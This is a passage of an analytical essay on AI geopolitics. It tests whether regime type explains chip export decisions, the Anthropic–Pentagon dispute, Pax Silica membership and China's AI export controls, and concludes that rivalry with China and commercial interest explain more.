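| V-Dem's regime type in 2025 | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy | Electoral autocracy |
| Was the refusal public? | Yes, in a statement by its chief executive | Ma criticized regulators publicly, but Ant then complied | Yes, in a lawsuit |
| Did a court hear it? | Yes, two did | No | Yes |
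| Who won? | Anthropic on the broad bans, the government on Pentagon work | The state | The government, which then tightened its own rules |
| What did it cost? | Exclusion from Pentagon work and, by the company's account, billions of dollars | The share sale, a fine of nearly $1 billion and about three-quarters of its value | Legal costs and a continuing duty to comply |

The comparison is limited because the US government was a customer demanding better terms, the Chinese government was regulating a lender, and the Indian government was policing speech by a foreign company. Even so, the clearest gap is between China and the other two countries. In the United States and India, a company can refuse openly, make the government explain itself to a judge, and stay in business. That fits a division between closed autocracies and all other regimes better than one between democracies and autocracies.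 The United States still differs from India in that a US judge found the government guilty of retaliation and stopped most of the punishment.

The fusion theory fails for Anthropic, which sued its own government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that trade associations, former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. The theory fits OpenAI, xAI and Google better, since their agreements gave the Pentagon substitutes for Claude.

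Techno-feudal theorists would expect the owner to win, but none of the three owners did. Anthropic came closest to showing the power of a platform. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and in April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. But the Pentagon had another supplier within a day of the collapse. A single company's refusal therefore cannot keep AI out of autonomous weapons or mass surveillance for long, whereas a law could bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

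## Whether states choose AI partners by regime type

If states chose AI partners by regime type, democracies would share chips and models with one another and withhold them from autocracies. Agreements made since 2025 only partly follow that pattern. In November 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced American chips to two Gulf monarchies.

### Chips for the Gulf

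The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300s each. The American Bazaar estimates that 35,000 of these chips are worth about $1 billion. Both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security monitors them.

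The approved chip sales to the Gulf are first installments. Humain says its projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia processors, according to Particle's *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, so the approval covers roughly 6 percent of that number. Elon Musk's xAI is the first customer for Humain's planned 500-megawatt data center. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) describes the sales as part of a "compute diplomacy" that took firm shape after President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025.

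Washington had earlier opposed such sales because the chips might leak to China, and the security conditions address that worry. The department announced no condition about how either monarchy uses AI on its own residents. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China are all closed autocracies, so regime type cannot explain why the United States allows these sales to the two monarchies but has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China.

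### Selling to the main rival

The United States has also allowed some chip sales to China. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips sold there. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January 2026. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and the sales could not reduce those customers' supply. Buyers had to pass checks, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The government also took 25 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials collected this as an import duty when each chip passed through the United States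 for a required inspection. The chips probably took this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the duty applied to the full price, the government's share was about $600 million. On November 17, the company said it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason. Beijing had obstructed the sales for months because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. A researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused to accept them.

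The elected government of the United States offered powerful chips to China, the autocracy it considers its main rival, with a 25 percent duty on the sales, and China was reluctant to buy them. American officials argued that supplying older chips would slow China's effort to make its own. That is a reasonable strategic argument, but the duty wasn't necessary for that purpose, so money was at least part of the motive.

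### Where the division holds

The best evidence for the democracy-autocracy division comes from export controls on chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and American companies dominate several other steps. The Netherlands and Japan both tightened their export rules in 2023, and the United States then adjusted its controls, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Anthropic credits these restrictions with keeping Chinese chipmakers from producing advanced chips in quantity. Three democracies gave up sales to deny a technology to an autocracy, as the division predicts.

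American licensing also treats most democracies better by default. Germany and Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips without Washington's approval, which the Gulf monarchies needed. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to writing the division into law. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the rule exempted certain allies and partners from its limits on chips. All 18 exempt partners were democracies. But the rule capped chip exports to Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, which V-Dem also counts as democracies, so even this policy favored close allies over other democracies. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

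The replacement, which BIS released on November 16, targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of chip power), equal to about 760 H200 chips.

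The restricted countries are mainly those under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among them, all autocracies. But the list has only about two dozen countries, and V-Dem counts 92 autocracies. Autocracies are more likely than other states to face restrictions, but most do not.

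The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely routes for smuggling to China. V-Dem classes Brazil and, with some uncertainty, Malaysia as democracies, and the other three as autocracies. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries but must report monthly. The restrictions depend on whether chips might reach China and who owns the company buying them.

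### Pax Silica by regime type

Singapore signed a joint declaration with Washington on protecting AI supply chains one day before it appeared on that list. The declaration came from Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce dependence on China for chips, minerals and energy. Seven countries signed at the start, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

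The table sorts the participating states by Nord and colleagues' classifications. It includes the Netherlands, which participates but has not signed, and leaves out the European Union, which joined in its own right.

| Regime type | Participants | Share of all states of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden | 11 of 31 (35%) |
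| Electoral democracy | Argentina, Greece, Israel, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, United Kingdom, United States | 8 of 56 (14%) |
| Electoral autocracy | El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Singapore | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| Closed autocracy | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 2 of 35 (6%) |

Nineteen of the 26 participants are democracies, and the more democratic a regime type is, the more likely its states are to take part. The largest gap in participation is between liberal and electoral democracies, which fits a graded view of regime type better than a split between democracies and autocracies. Wealth could explain much of this pattern, since liberal democracies tend to be rich and rich countries have more to offer a chip supply chain.

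Autocracies are better represented at the center of Pax Silica than at its edge. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which carries the State Department's text, lists ten signatories to the November declaration. Four of them (India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) are autocracies, and none belongs to the EU. The signatories say they are united by a shared interest in the "sovereignty, security, and prosperity" of their peoples. When India joined in February, the American ambassador called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", which describes the membership better than the words of Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, who spoke of what happens "when free people join forces" (both quoted in The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026)).

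China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders signed on July 16 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. Xinhua and Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) together name ten founders besides China: Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. Of these ten, only Brazil is classified as a democracy in V-Dem's data for 2025.

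The two groups give the division some support, because Pax Silica is mostly democratic and the named members of the Chinese-led body are mostly autocratic. The comparison is incomplete, since some of the Chinese-led body's African and Asian founders may be democracies. Membership also requires little of a state and doesn't commit it to one side. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration less than three weeks before it helped found the Chinese-led body.

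### Disputes among democracies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using some of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The restriction, which the department later lifted, applied to foreigners in general. If democracies routinely shared AI with one another, it would have exempted British or Japanese users.

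The longest-running dispute is over European rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Washington barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The US trade office threatened to penalize European companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had approved chip exports to G42 and Humain.

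Pax Silica has also become a way to press for lighter AI rules. At its June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That commitment conflicts with the approach of the EU's AI Act, although the EU had joined Pax Silica the same week.

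Britain has tried harder to please Washington and has still come under pressure. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, note that a US-British technology deal was reportedly suspended in December 2025 over British food safety standards, which are unrelated to AI. They also cite American pressure on Denmark over Greenland as a sign of how Washington might use other countries' dependence on its AI.

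European governments have responded with plans to rely less on American technology. In 2025 the EU announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Most of those chips would probably come from Nvidia, so the plan would move data centers to Europe without ending the dependence. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that a foreign model running in a local data center soon falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, because every advanced chip factory needs its machines and continued servicing. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe uses this leverage poorly in negotiations because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy.

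Washington has threatened Europeans with tariffs and visa bans, but it has not cut off their chips as it has cut off China's. Defenders of the division can point to this important difference as evidence that these are quarrels within the democratic camp. Still, a European government that wants predictable access to American AI has gained little from being a democracy.

### China's controls and its open models

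On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions that would require a license. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for uses such as national defense. The licensing rules would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and were trained on "important data." They would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

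Running a covered model on foreign computers would count as an export. Already published technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get automatic licenses. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the draft is under review. ChinaTalk says earlier revisions did not require this.

China's proposed AI export controls depend on the technology and on who would own or run it abroad, not on whether the buyer is a democracy or an autocracy. The commerce ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse by hostile groups and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). ChinaTalk sees the catalog as a source of leverage for Beijing over countries that depend on the listed technologies. Both motives could apply, and neither has much to do with other countries' political systems.

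Companies in democracies have readily used Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Amazon's cloud service offers models from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Governments have been warier of Chinese apps, which send users' data to China. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. All three are liberal democracies, so regime type may matter, but a simpler explanation for the different treatment is that a downloaded model can run without sending data to its developer. US policymakers have also discussed restricting the downloadable models.

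### States outside the contest

Most governments are neither leading AI powers nor firmly committed to one. Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine learning researchers. They argue that other countries can secure access to the best models by attaching themselves to one power (their main example is Britain), playing the two against each other (Malaysia) or trying to build their own (France). V-Dem classes all three countries as democracies, so regime type does not predict which strategy a state will choose. Size, industry and existing alliances look like better guides.

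The scholars Yujia He and Richard Heeks object to describing AI competition as a cold war. *Why We Must Move Past US-China AI Cold War Binary Thinking* (Vota, 2025) summarizes their argument that this description exaggerates how far capability is confined to the United States and China and makes cooperation on research and regulation harder. The EU matches China in patents held by AI firms, and developers in poorer countries adapt open models from American, Chinese and European companies to local languages. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cooperates on AI with both the United States and China.

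Winter-Levy and Leicht's figures on compute are a strong reply to He and Heeks on frontier models, because training those models takes compute rather than patents. He and Heeks are more convincing about everyday uses, for which a smaller model in the right language may serve better than the best one in English. Both accounts count against dividing states into democracies and autocracies, because the states they describe choose suppliers mostly by price, access and risk. The Asia Society suggests that Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica could bargain together for advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models, a demand partners make when they do not trust a patron's goodwill.

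### Rivalry, commerce or regime type

The cases above allow a rough comparison of the three explanations:

| Decision | Regime type | Rivalry with China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for the Gulf | Against | Fits, given the conditions | Fits |
| No Blackwell chips for China | Fits | Fits | Against |
| H200 chips for China | Against | Mostly against | Fits |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Fits | Fits | Against |
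| New licenses for five countries | Mixed | Fits | Mostly against |
| June limit on foreign users of Anthropic's models | Against | Unclear | Against |
| Pressure on European rules | Against | Against | Fits |

Of these seven decisions, mostly American, rivalry with China explains the most, including both that regime type explains. Commercial interest explains the main exceptions. A government that wants American chips therefore has more reason to keep them away from China than to hold fair elections. A different selection of decisions could change the totals, but only a very different one could put regime type first.

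Regime type may still matter indirectly, by influencing which countries become rivals. In the 1980s Japan, a democracy and an ally, threatened American dominance in memory chips. Washington forced a trade agreement on it in 1986 and imposed tariffs the next year, but did not try to cut Japan off from advanced technology. The United States has treated China much more harshly, partly because China is a military competitor. Chip licenses cannot show how much of that military competition comes from one-party rule and how much would exist between two powers of this size under any governments.
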